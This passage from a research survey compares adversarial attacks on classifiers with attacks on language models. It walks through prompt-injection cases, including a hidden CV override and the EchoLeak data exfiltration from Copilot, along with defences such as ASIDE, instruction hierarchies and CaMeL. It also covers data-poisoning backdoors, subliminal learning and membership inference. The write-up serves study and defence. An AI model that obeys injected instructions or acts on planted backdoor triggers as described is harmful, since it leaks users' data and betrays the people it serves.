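Brown and colleagues also let the classifier abstain when it was uncertain about an image, much as a language model can refuse a request. To keep it from always abstaining, they required it to classify at least 80% of a set of ordinary photographs correctly. The same trade-off applies to language models, but a developer would have to decide which of an enormous variety of unusual requests count as ordinary.

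## Is prompt injection an adversarial example or a failure to separate instructions from data?

The assistant in the earlier example, which forwards the user's inbox to a stranger, reads the attacker's message correctly and carries out an ordinary task, so it isn't obvious what has gone wrong. Security specialists have described the fault as a kind of code injection, as a misuse of the assistant's authority, and as a mistake about who is giving the instructions. Only the last description makes prompt injection closely resemble an adversarial example, and the three descriptions lead to different defences.

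### From a CV to a leaked file

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a recruiter who uses a language model to check CVs against the requirements of a job:

1. An applicant hides a sentence in the CV that tells the model to disregard its instructions and approve the candidate.
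2. The recruiter's software joins its own instruction and the CV into one prompt.
3. The model follows the applicant's sentence and approves the CV.
4. The recruiter interviews someone who may not meet the requirements.

An applicant could similarly get a wrong "yes" from a classifier by filling the CV with keywords. But Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that an applicant can also use hidden text to instruct a language model to ignore candidates who worked for a particular company. This wouldn't work on a classifier that scores each CV separately, because one applicant's CV can't lower another's score.

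The harm can be greater when the model has access to private files. EchoLeak was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an employee's email and documents. Reddy and Gujral (2025) explain in *EchoLeak* how an outsider with no access to Copilot could have stolen data by sending a single email. When the employee later asked Copilot for sensitive information, its reply would include a web address for an image, with the information encoded in the address. The employee's software would load the image automatically, sending the information out of the company without the employee clicking on anything.

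Copilot had a classifier for detecting injections, a filter for external links and a browser rule about which sites could supply content, and the attack got past all three. Getting past the classifier was an evasion attack, much like getting spam past an email filter. Getting around the browser rule was ordinary web hacking. Prompt injection was only one part of the attack, but the other parts would have achieved nothing without it.

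INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw critical in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), with a severity of 9.3 out of 10. The vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists no known exploitation as of June 14, 2025, and SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft patched the flaw.

By 2026, people were trying indirect injection outside research. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text designed to manipulate AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments.

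### The comparison with SQL injection

SQL is a language for giving commands to databases. Suppose a customer types a surname into a website, and the website's software inserts it into a command that looks up the customer's orders. If the software simply joins the two pieces of text, a visitor can type punctuation that ends the surname early and then add a new command. The database runs both commands because nothing in the joined text marks which part the programmer wrote.

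The recruiter's software has the same flaw when it joins an instruction to a CV, and Vassilev and colleagues base their comparison on this similarity. Official records also put EchoLeak in this family. INCIBE classifies it as command injection, and GCVE uses a broader category for software that fails to neutralise "special elements" in text it passes on.

Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries. The software sends the database a command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's input separately, so the input can fill the slot but can't become a command. David C says that SQL injection is now rare in websites, although it took about a decade of breaches before safer methods became standard.

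He rejects the comparison with SQL injection because he thinks it leads developers to expect a similar fix for prompt injection. A language model has no separate processes for running instructions and storing data. It only predicts the next token. There are also no "special elements" to remove, since an instruction in English can consist entirely of ordinary words and an attacker can rephrase it endlessly. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate prompt injection as they can SQL injection.

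Vassilev and colleagues say the two flaws are similar but don't claim that the same fix will work, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. Both sides agree that mixing trusted and untrusted text makes attacks possible.

The point about next-token prediction is also limited, because it describes what a model outputs and reveals little about what the model represents internally. The experiments on refusal found that models trained to predict tokens can represent whether a request is harmful, and they might also represent who wrote a piece of text. The point does imply that any such ability is learned, whereas a database separates commands from data by a fixed rule.

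### A deputy that anyone can confuse

David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting for them. In EchoLeak, the deputy was Copilot, which could read company files that the attacker could not.

This account explains why the harm depends on the system around the model. The email would have been harmless if Copilot had been unable to read private files or send data out. The account also suggests a simple precaution, which David C takes from an online discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. A company wouldn't let a stranger use its internal tools, so it shouldn't let a model use them while the model is reading a stranger's email.

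Ordinary programs, not only statistical models, can be confused deputies. David C claims that programmers can repair those programs but not language models. The confused deputy account doesn't explain why the model is so easy to confuse, so it is compatible with either of the other two accounts.

### Misjudging who wrote the text

Prompt injection may also be a classification error. Chat software puts tags around each part of the context to show whether it came from the system prompt, the user, a tool or the model itself. If the model infers from the tags and the wording which text it should obey, an attacker can choose wording that leads it to obey the wrong text.

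In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested this with probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's activations. They put identical passages of web text inside different tags and trained the probes to identify the tag. Since the passages were the same, the probes could only learn how the tags changed the activations.

They then applied the probes to real conversations in which they had relabelled the user's text as tool output. Across the four models they tested, the probes still gave this text a 76% to 88% probability of coming from the user, and never more than 20% of coming from a tool. If the models had relied on the tags, the probes should have identified the text as tool output. In another test, text written in the style of a model's private reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with the correct tags, 83% with no tags, and 85% with user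 tags.

A simplified calculation shows how wording can outweigh a tag. Suppose the two sources are equally likely at first. The tag makes a tool 20 times as likely as the user, but the wording makes the user 100 times as likely as a tool. The odds are then:

$$\frac{P(\text{user})}{P(\text{tool})} = \frac{100}{20} = 5$$

The model would assign a probability of about 83% to the text coming from the user. If training gave the tag a weight of 2,000 instead of 20, the probability would fall to about 5%, but an attacker could then use more convincing wording. A parameterised query in effect gives the tag infinite weight, so no wording can overcome it. On this view, the code-injection and classification accounts describe the same problem, but differ on whether a fixed rule or a learned judgement separates instructions from data.

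Ye and colleagues also found that the probes could predict whether an attack would work. They placed one fixed command in web pages with 212 different framings, some of which claimed that the command came from the user. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time when the model's activations made the command look least like the user's text, and 70% of the time when they made it look most like the user's text. In a separate experiment, they reworded other injected text to keep its argument but remove the style of the role it imitated, and the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

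These results are good evidence that injections succeed partly because models misjudge the source of text, although the probes covered only four open models with 20 billion to 120 billion weights. The agent experiment is weaker evidence about the cause, because the framings might have made the command more persuasive as well as more like the user's. Ye and colleagues partly addressed this by checking framings that all claimed to come from the user, and found the same pattern.

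Prompt injection still differs from an ordinary adversarial example in what the correct output depends on. The correct label for an image depends only on what the image shows, so we can write it as $y(x)$. The correct response to an instruction also depends on its source $s$, so we write it as $a(x, s)$. If a user and a stranger both write "Forward this email to Anna", no model can distinguish the two requests from that sentence alone. The model also needs reliable information about the source, and it has to give that information enough weight.

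### Marking data so that the text cannot change its label

In *ASIDE*, Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025) tried to show the model which parts of a prompt are instructions and which are data, in a form an attacker cannot imitate. They measured success with a separation score, based on 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test adds an unrelated instruction, called a probe, to either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt. A model scores high if it carries out the probe in the instruction part but not in the data part. An earlier study by Zverev's group had found that none of the models it tested reliably separated instructions from data, even with careful prompts or extra training.

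In a normal language model, a word has the same embedding wherever it appears. ASIDE changes the embedding if the word is part of the data. It divides the embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a, b) \rightarrow (-b, a)$$

For example, (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The two versions are at right angles, because 3 × (−1) + 1 × 3 = 0, and they have the same length. The application decides which text to rotate based on where it came from, so nothing an attacker writes in a document can undo the rotation.

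Zverev and colleagues trained six models on ordinary instructions, with no examples of attacks. ASIDE raised the separation score by 12.3 to 44.1 percentage points over standard models that had tags and a prompt explaining which part was data. The average success rate of indirect injection fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one test and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. On the test where ASIDE helped least, the rate fell from 45% to 36%.

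This experiment changes a suspected cause and leaves the training data the same, so it is strong evidence that poor separation contributes to prompt injection. But ASIDE did not reduce the success rate to zero, as a parameterised query would have. Even when every data token carries a mark that the attacker cannot remove, the model has to learn not to obey marked text, and it learns this imperfectly. The models were also small (7 billion to 13 billion weights), and the tests used fixed attacks rather than attackers who could adapt to ASIDE.

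### Teaching a model to rank its sources

Larger developers have mostly kept the usual architecture and trained models to follow an instruction hierarchy. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe the order that OpenAI uses: system instructions come first, followed by the application developer's, the user's and finally any in the output of a tool. If $B_{i-1}$ is the set of replies that satisfy the higher-ranking instructions and $C_i$ is the set that satisfies the next one, the rule is:

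$$B_i = \begin{cases} B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some reply satisfies both} \\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the developer requires replies entirely in English and a web page contains an instruction to reply entirely in French. No reply can satisfy both, so the model should ignore the instruction in the web page.

However, many injections do not create such a conflict. For example, an assistant can summarise the morning's email and also forward the inbox to a stranger. The rule, read literally, permits this because one response can satisfy both instructions. The hierarchy therefore protects the user only if a higher-ranking instruction also bars text from tools from authorising new actions, or if the model has learned to apply that restriction by default.

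Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini with reinforcement learning on simple tasks in which instructions of different priority conflicted. During training, a second model repeatedly tried to write messages that would make GPT-5-Mini violate the order of priority, and a short program checked the replies. The share of attacks that GPT-5-Mini resisted rose from 44% to 100% on OpenAI's fixed test of prompt injection, but only from 88% to 91% on a public test.

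They also paid 127 people to attack the model, with a bonus for success. The attackers could revise their attempts after each failure. They worked on the same kinds of task as those in the training set, not specifically on indirect injection.

| Model | Average attempts per task | Attacks that eventually succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% |
| GPT-5-Mini after training | 52 | 11.7% |
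| The trained model with a second check on its replies | 43 | 7.1% |

Training therefore helped a great deal, even against people who could adapt. But when Guo and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an attacking model against the improved GPT-5-Mini, the attacker's success rate gradually rose. We would expect this if the model relied on a learned boundary, since an attacker who keeps searching can find places where the boundary is wrong. The training also slightly reduced quality. In comparisons with an older OpenAI model, GPT-5-Mini won 71% of conversations before the training and 66% after it.

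It is unclear whether the training taught the model to recognise the source of a message or just attacks. Ye and colleagues think current defences mostly teach models to recognise attacks, which would leave them vulnerable to new ones. The improvement on unfamiliar attacks and tasks in *IH-Challenge* suggests that its training taught something more general. Applying Ye and colleagues' probes to GPT-5-Mini before and after training would help settle the question, because if the model got better at recognising the source, its activations should follow the tags more closely.

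Other models have gained less. *Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) reports that models follow rules well, but that their performance drops sharply when the context contains a conflicting instruction. Its best training method raised the score for completing tasks when instructions conflicted to 70.7 on a Qwen model, but only to 15.2 on a Llama model.

One possible reason is that developers train models to rely on tools. *Evaluating using Mock Tool Calls to Quarantine Untrusted Prompt Inputs* (2026) speculates that models sometimes rank tool output too highly because, in training, search results and program outputs are usually more accurate than the user. A model could learn to trust tools for facts and then wrongly trust instructions in their output too.

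A rule against ever following text from a tool would also be too strict. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) describes a company that requires its assistant to obey a secure permission checker, whose decisions arrive as tool output. The assistant should obey the checker because the company gave the checker that authority, but it should not obey a document that only claims to contain the checker's decision. Authority therefore depends on what the developer and user have delegated, as well as on which channel the text came through. A database doesn't have this problem because the value in a parameterised query never has any authority.

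### What tools and memory add to the attack surface

A classifier's mistake can still have serious consequences when the classifier is part of a larger program. Vassilev and colleagues mention altered stop signs that a vision system classified as speed limit signs. But the programmer has already decided what a car will do for each label, so an attacker can only cause one of those planned responses at the wrong time. An attacker who controls an assistant's instructions can combine its tools in ways the developer never considered.

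*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three features that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to text an attacker can write, and a way to send information out. Copilot had all three. Removing any one would block this kind of theft, though an assistant that can't send anything out might still delete files.

A spam filter also reads text from strangers, and its developer may have trained it on private messages. But it normally returns only "spam" or "not spam", so an attacker can extract little private data with a single message. Researchers can measure a classifier's accuracy without knowing which program will use its labels, but they cannot measure the severity of an injection by testing the model alone, because the harm depends on what the model can read and do.

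Memory allows an attack to outlast the conversation in which it began. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list stored memory as a route for prompt injection, alongside retrieved documents and tool outputs. An adversarial image normally affects only the decision about that image, but text an assistant saves to memory may influence later tasks after the original web page has disappeared. In July, Constantin (2026) reported in *AI agent security* that four research teams had broken AI agents in ten days, with poisoned memory among the attacks.

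A prompt injection attack can also spread between users. Vassilev and colleagues describe an email containing instructions for an assistant to send similar emails to everyone in the user's contact list. If the recipients' assistants have the same weakness, the message can spread like a computer worm. A misclassified image cannot spread this way by itself, because the classifier outputs a label that does not contain the image.

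### Setting limits outside the model

If developers cannot rely on a model to follow only the right instructions, they can restrict what it can do when it follows the wrong ones. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has read untrusted text, the text should not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Ordinary software enforces this limit, so the limit doesn't depend on the model detecting an attack.

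The simplest way to do this is to use the language model as a classifier. Suppose an assistant has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. If one model both reads the files and sends the email, instructions in a malicious file could make it send confidential documents elsewhere. The software can instead give each file to a separate model that has no tools and can answer only "invoice" or "not an invoice". Another model then sends the files marked as invoices without reading instructions from any of them. An attacker can still get a malicious file sent to the accounts department by mistake, but could have done the same with a real invoice.

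The recruiter could use a similar design. A separate model reads each CV and fills in a fixed form, with entries such as years of experience and highest degree, and ordinary software ranks the candidates. Prompt injection then closely resembles an evasion attack on a classifier. A hidden sentence in a CV can still make the model exaggerate that candidate's experience, but it can no longer change what the system records about anyone else.

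Many tasks need more than a label or a form. CaMeL, a 2025 framework by Debenedetti and colleagues, handles some of these by having a language model write a program before anyone has shown it untrusted data. David C describes their paper as one of the first major publications on preventing prompt injection through system design. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the method with a user who asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. The model sees only this request and writes three steps:

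1. Read today's calendar and store the result.
2. Have a separate model with no tools put the result into a readable format.
3. Email the formatted schedule to the boss's address.

Software then runs the program. If a calendar entry contains an injection, the second model may follow it and write something false or malicious. But it cannot add a fourth step or change the recipient, because the program already contains the address. The first model never reads the calendar, so the injection cannot affect it.

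This gives a strong guarantee about which steps the assistant takes but a weaker one about their content, so the boss might still receive a false schedule. The guarantee is weaker if the program has to take an address from an untrusted email, since an attacker could supply it. Even a fixed set of harmless-looking tools can be risky. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an assistant limited to finding and moving files could copy confidential ones to a public drive if an injection controls which files it chooses.

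These limits also make the assistant less useful. An assistant that answers questions from a database can no longer change its search after seeing the first results. A programming assistant that sees only a strict description of someone else's code loses explanations and examples that might help it. Asking the user to approve every action would keep more flexibility, but tired users may approve harmful actions. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues therefore recommend designing agents for particular applications, and consider it unlikely that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable guarantees.

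### Why this does not make an image classifier accurate

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that adversarial images remain an unsolved problem after more than a decade of research, but they think developers can build secure systems around vulnerable language models. This is possible because securing a system requires different guarantees from making a model robust.

Software can protect the schedule just by checking that the email goes to the address the user authorised, without understanding the calendar. Protecting an image classifier's accuracy would require checking that a picture labelled "panda" really shows a panda. A program that could do this reliably would itself be a robust classifier, and the developer could use it instead of the original.

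Limits outside the model can still reduce the harm from a wrong label, but they don't correct the label. For example, a car could use a map to cap its speed even when its classifier misreads a sign.

The same is true when a language model judges content. CaMeL can prevent a calendar entry from redirecting an email, but it can't guarantee that the schedule is accurate, just as the recruiter's fixed form can't guarantee that an applicant has the experience it records. Once software stops an attacker from choosing actions, the remaining attacks make the model misjudge what it reads, and outside limits protect a language model from these no better than they protect an image classifier.

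## Do poisoning, privacy attacks and model theft carry over from classifiers to language models?

Jailbreaks and prompt injections target a finished model. An attacker can also corrupt a model during training, or use its outputs to learn what it was trained on or to copy it. These attacks began with classifiers, and NIST's taxonomy lists several of them for both kinds of AI. All of them work on language models to some extent, but poisoning and the recovery of training data are more dangerous there, and membership inference is much less reliable.

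### A trigger tied to a wrong label

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how a company that trains a classifier for a customer could hide a backdoor in it. They copied some training images of handwritten digits, brightened one pixel in a corner that is otherwise always dark, and gave the copies a wrong label. Then they trained the network on both the originals and the copies. They tried all 90 ways of mislabeling one digit as another. In every case, the network gave the attacker's label to more than 99.9% of the marked images, while its error rate on ordinary digits rose by at most 0.17 percentage points, too little for a customer testing it on ordinary digits to notice.

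The attack also worked on street signs. With a yellow square as the trigger, the network labelled about 90% of marked stop signs as speed limit signs. Gu and colleagues stuck a Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. Part of the backdoor survived when they retrained the network's final layers on Swedish signs. The retrained network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger.

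Backdoors have a different cause from adversarial examples. Gu and colleagues expect backdoors to remain a threat even if someone solves adversarial examples, because neural networks are supposed to recognise particular properties of an input and respond to them. A backdoored network has correctly learned a rule from its data, but an attacker wrote some of that data. A language model trained on an attacker's text should be vulnerable for the same reason.

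### How much poisoned data does an attacker need?

Researchers have usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data. The attack on the SpamBayes filter used 1% of the messages, and the digit backdoor worked when marked images made up 10% of the training set. Earlier work on language models assumed that the attacker controlled a share of the pre-training text, such as 0.1%. If attackers needed a fixed percentage, large models would be very hard to poison, because developers train them on far more text.

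Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. The study came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and generally gave the larger models more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text. Each contained an ordinary passage, then a trigger, then several hundred random tokens. They wanted the model to write gibberish after the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

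The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. The average poisoned document had 1,680 tokens, so an attacker who needed to poison 0.1% of that model's 260 billion training tokens would have to plant about 155,000 documents, roughly 600 times as many.

A plausible explanation is that ordinary documents don't contain the trigger, so even a huge number of them gives the model little evidence against the attacker's rule. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the poison's smaller share of the training data. By contrast, an attacker who wants to make a spam filter useless for all email needs enough poison to outweigh the clean examples. This fits Debar and colleagues' view that damaging a whole language model through its data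 would be harder than attacking particular topics.

The same reasoning should apply to classifiers, so these results don't show that language models are unusual. Gu and colleagues varied the percentage of marked digits but not the size of the clean dataset, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the attacker needs a certain percentage of marked digits or a certain number. Researchers could find out by training image classifiers on more and more clean pictures while keeping the number of poisoned ones fixed.

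Souly and colleagues chose gibberish, a mild form of misbehaviour, because they could measure it during pre-training, without also training the model to follow instructions. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the safety training that chatbots receive later. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. More complicated behaviour might also need more poison, and the largest models today have far more than 13 billion weights.

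Souly and colleagues tested a more harmful backdoor during fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct learned to refuse harmful requests unless they contained the trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success, which again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. However, an attacker may find it harder to get poisoned examples into fine-tuning data than to post documents on the internet. The researchers suggest that an attacker could infiltrate the contractors who supply the data, but say less is known about whether this would work.

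### From a planted label to a planted behaviour

An attacker who poisons a digit classifier can only make it give the wrong one of ten labels. A poisoned language model could give harmful advice, refuse to help or insert hidden flaws into a program. Attackers also have more ways to plant a backdoor in a language model. Researchers have done it through pre-training text, example replies and the human ratings used to train the reward model.

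Backdoors that cause very different behaviours may share parts of a mechanism. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, planted seven backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model misjudge whether a text was positive or negative, as a backdoor in a classifier might, and another made it give dangerous advice to users in a particular country. They used a sparse autoencoder to look for internal features that changed in more than one backdoored model.

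The researchers found five features. Suppressing one of them cut the success of the misjudgement backdoor by 96% and that of the dangerous-advice backdoor by 79%, although the researchers had used neither backdoor to find the features. Suppressing the same feature had no effect on a backdoor that locked the model behind a password, but strengthening the feature unlocked the model without the password 94% of the time. Suppression also worked less well on the misjudgement backdoor when the researchers planted it by editing the weights directly.

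Gu and colleagues had found a similar signal in their street-sign network, where three groups of neurons responded only to the trigger. Strengthening the connections into these neurons made the backdoor more effective after retraining. So in both kinds of model, researchers could find an internal signal for the backdoor and use it to change the model's behaviour. But the neurons in the sign network detected particular stickers, whereas the features in Qwen were active across backdoors with different triggers. The Qwen features may represent something more general, such as a departure from the model's usual behaviour.

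### Backdoors that nobody wrote into the data

In BadNets, the poisoned images contain both the trigger and the wrong label, but a language model can learn a backdoor from examples that contain neither the trigger nor the behaviour it later produces. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which 20% were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless recipes without fish.

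They then asked the model questions unrelated to cooking. None of its answers were harmful or hostile when a user wanted to make money quickly, but 4.3% were when the user wanted to do so in the maritime industry. The rate was zero for a user bored on a road trip and 8.7% for one bored on a fishing trip. The model had extended the trigger from fish dishes to the sea, and the behaviour from dangerous recipes to harmful or hostile answers in general.

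These rates are low, but another experiment produced a much stronger effect. After training on harmless conversations mixed with 20% insecure code, GPT-4o gave bad answers to 22.3% of general questions if the system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4%, even when insecure code made up 90% of the data. Training the model first on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations did not remove the problem. A developer who tested only ordinary questions could wrongly conclude that the later training had worked.

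The harmful examples in these experiments would be fairly easy to spot, since anyone can see that a recipe contains poison. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues reported that harmless-looking data can also have surprising effects. Marcus recounts that a model they fine-tuned on outdated bird names began to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century. In an inductive backdoor, the model learns both the trigger and the behaviour by generalising, so a search of the training data for either one might find nothing.

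Marcus attributes this to building machines that learn correlations. That may be part of the explanation, but an image classifier also learns correlations and cannot generalise from bird names to a historical period. To do so, it would need to have already learned about the period and to have outputs that could express this knowledge.

Backdoors can also generalise more simply, from one trigger to related ones. In *Lilith* (2026), a backdoor planted with a single trigger could be activated by a family of related triggers that were not in the training data. The attack worked across several datasets and network designs, and its success depended mainly on how similarly the network represented the triggers. Removing the one trigger a defender has found may therefore not remove the backdoor.

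### Learning from data that seems to contain nothing

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through apparently unrelated data. Cloud and colleagues first described it in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, set out the usual experiment:

1. A language model called the teacher receives an instruction to love cats, then continues lists of random numbers.
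2. Researchers discard every reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. They fine-tune a second model, the student, on the remaining lists.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal, and it says "cat" more often than before.

Cloud and colleagues also demonstrated the effect in a small digit classifier, so it is one of the few phenomena in this field that researchers have tested in both kinds of model. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated that experiment 100 times. Their network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra ones with no meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits in the normal way. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher, but learned only to copy the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise.

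The student never trained on a picture of a digit or on any of the teacher's digit outputs. It still classified 55.3% of real digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing.

A short calculation shows how this can happen. Let $g_{\text{copy}}$ be the gradient of the loss for copying the extra outputs, and $g_{\text{trait}}$ the gradient of the loss for recognising digits. If the student takes a small step of size $\eta$ to improve its copying, its loss on digits changes by about:

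$$\Delta L_{\text{trait}} \approx -\eta\; g_{\text{trait}}\cdot g_{\text{copy}}$$

When the product of the two gradients is positive, getting better at copying also makes the student slightly better at recognising digits. The teacher's digit outputs and extra outputs rely on the same hidden layers. If the student has the same starting weights as the teacher, copying the extra outputs moves its hidden layers towards the teacher's, which also helps it recognise digits.

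The two gradients were almost at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.0075, but their dot product was positive on 78% of the steps. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the student copied the extra outputs as well as before. This is strong evidence that, in the classifier, the removed part caused the student to learn digits.

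The equation applies equally to language models, but the evidence for them is less clear. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested small Pythia models that differed in their starting weights, the order of their training data, or both. The researchers compared each student with control students trained on numbers from an ordinary model. The table shows how often a student's preference for the teacher's animal was stronger than any control's, and the median increase in the animal's probability in those cases.

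| What the teacher and student shared | Students that beat every control | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Everything (same model) | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Data order, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

Shared starting weights therefore made the effect much stronger but were not necessary. Some of the signal was simply how often the teacher used each number. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's lists with random numbers that matched only those frequencies, Pythia students kept 40% to 92% of the effect. Students from another model family, OLMo, kept 5% to 36%.

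Nief and colleagues doubt that subliminal learning reliably passes on behaviour. They attribute the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small addition to the weights. In their experiments, the effect disappeared when they fine-tuned all the weights and usually weakened when they changed the system prompt. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt from training and in 12.9% without it, compared with 8.9% before training.

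LoRA can't be the whole explanation, because Tang and colleagues found the effect in a small Pythia model after fine-tuning all its weights, and the digit classifier did not use LoRA. To rely on the effect, an attacker would need to know a good deal about how the developer will train and use the student. The effect still matters for poisoning, because *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that backdoors can spread this way too. A model trained on another model's outputs might then acquire a backdoor even if its developer checked every example for harmful content.

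### Was this text in the training data?

Poisoning changes a model through its training data, while membership inference uses the model to learn about the data. An unusually low loss on an example suggests that it was in the training set. The difficulty is deciding what counts as unusual, since any good language model has a low loss on a common phrase. An attacker can correct for this by subtracting the loss of a second model, called a reference model:

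$$\text{score}(x) = L(x; M) - L(x; M_{\text{ref}})$$

Suppose a nursery rhyme has a loss of 1.0 on both the target and reference models, while a private email has a loss of 3.0 on the target and 3.6 on the reference. Subtracting the reference loss from the target loss gives a score of 0 for the rhyme and −0.6 for the email. The email is therefore more likely to have been in the target's training data, even though its loss on the target is higher.

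In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced LiRA, a stronger attack that uses many reference models. They argued that average accuracy is a poor measure of privacy because an attack could do little better than guessing for most people and still identify a few with near certainty. They therefore recommended measuring how many members an attack finds when it wrongly flags at most 0.1% of non-members.

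LiRA's attacker trains some reference models with the example and some without it, then checks which group the target model resembles. Suppose the loss on the example averages 2.0 in models that saw it and 2.4 in models that did not, with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both groups. If the losses are normally distributed and the two possibilities were equally likely at first, a target loss of 2.1 makes the odds that the target saw the example $e^{(1.5^2-0.5^2)/2} = e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, which is a probability of 73%. If training on the example had lowered the average loss only to 2.38, the same target loss would give a probability of 54%.

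Language models seem closer to the second case. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried five attacks on Pythia models with up to 12 billion weights. They mainly report the AUC, which is the probability that an attack rates a random member as more likely to have been in the training data than a random non-member. It ranges from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for a perfect attack. No attack reached 0.6 except on code from GitHub.

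These attacks used at most one reference model, so they might have been too weak. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues therefore trained more than 4,000 models, with up to a billion weights each, to run LiRA properly (*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, 2025).

| Target | Attack | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 12 billion weights | Loss alone | 0.513 |
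| Pythia, 12 billion weights | Loss minus one reference model's | 0.558 |
| Six models from 10 million to 1 billion weights, one pass through the data | LiRA, 128 reference models | 0.547 to 0.699 |
| 44 million weights, one pass | LiRA | 0.620 |
| 44 million weights, two passes through half as much data | LiRA | 0.744 |
| 140 million weights, ten passes | LiRA | 0.797 |

LiRA clearly did better than guessing, so the poor results of earlier attacks were partly due to weak methods. But its score stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, and an attacker could hardly afford to train 128 copies of a commercial language model.

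The last three rows suggest why. Developers often train image classifiers on the same pictures many times, but they usually train a language model on its pre-training text about once. One pass lowers the loss on each document only slightly, and training on later documents can undo some of that change. Hayes and colleagues found that examples from late in training were generally easier to identify.

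Membership is also harder to define for text. A new Wikipedia article may contain quotations and stock phrases that were already in the training data. Duan and colleagues checked every run of seven words in documents that were officially not in the training set. On average, 32.5% of the runs in Wikipedia articles and 41.0% of those in medical papers appeared somewhere in the training data. Such a document is partly a member, so an attack that flags it for its low loss isn't exactly wrong. Duan and colleagues also changed a few tokens in real members, and the attacks confidently classified the altered texts as non-members, even though a model that leaked almost all of someone's email would still breach their privacy.

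Of the text measured, GitHub code had the most overlap and was also the easiest to attack, so overlap can't be the full explanation. But it helps explain misleading earlier results. Some researchers had used recent documents as examples of text the model hadn't trained on, so their attacks may have detected a text's date rather than whether the model had trained on it.

The contrast with classifiers is also smaller than it once seemed. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA loses much of its advantage against classifiers trained with standard methods to prevent overfitting. In *Estimating Model-Level Membership Inference Vulnerability Without Reference Models*, Dodd and Shilov (2025) compared ten image classifier designs with five sizes of GPT-2. They place all of these models on a continuum according to how much training reduces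 a model's uncertainty about the examples it has seen. On this account, membership inference has the same cause in both kinds of model, but the signal is usually weaker in a language model.

### Why a language model can recite its training data

Membership inference requires the attacker to already have a candidate text, while data extraction recovers the text itself from the model's weights. Extraction therefore also differs from stealing files through an assistant's tools.

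A classifier doesn't output anything like its training data. To recover a picture from a classifier $f$, the attacker has to run it backwards by searching for an input that gets a high probability for some label $y$:

$$\max_{x}\; f_y(x)$$

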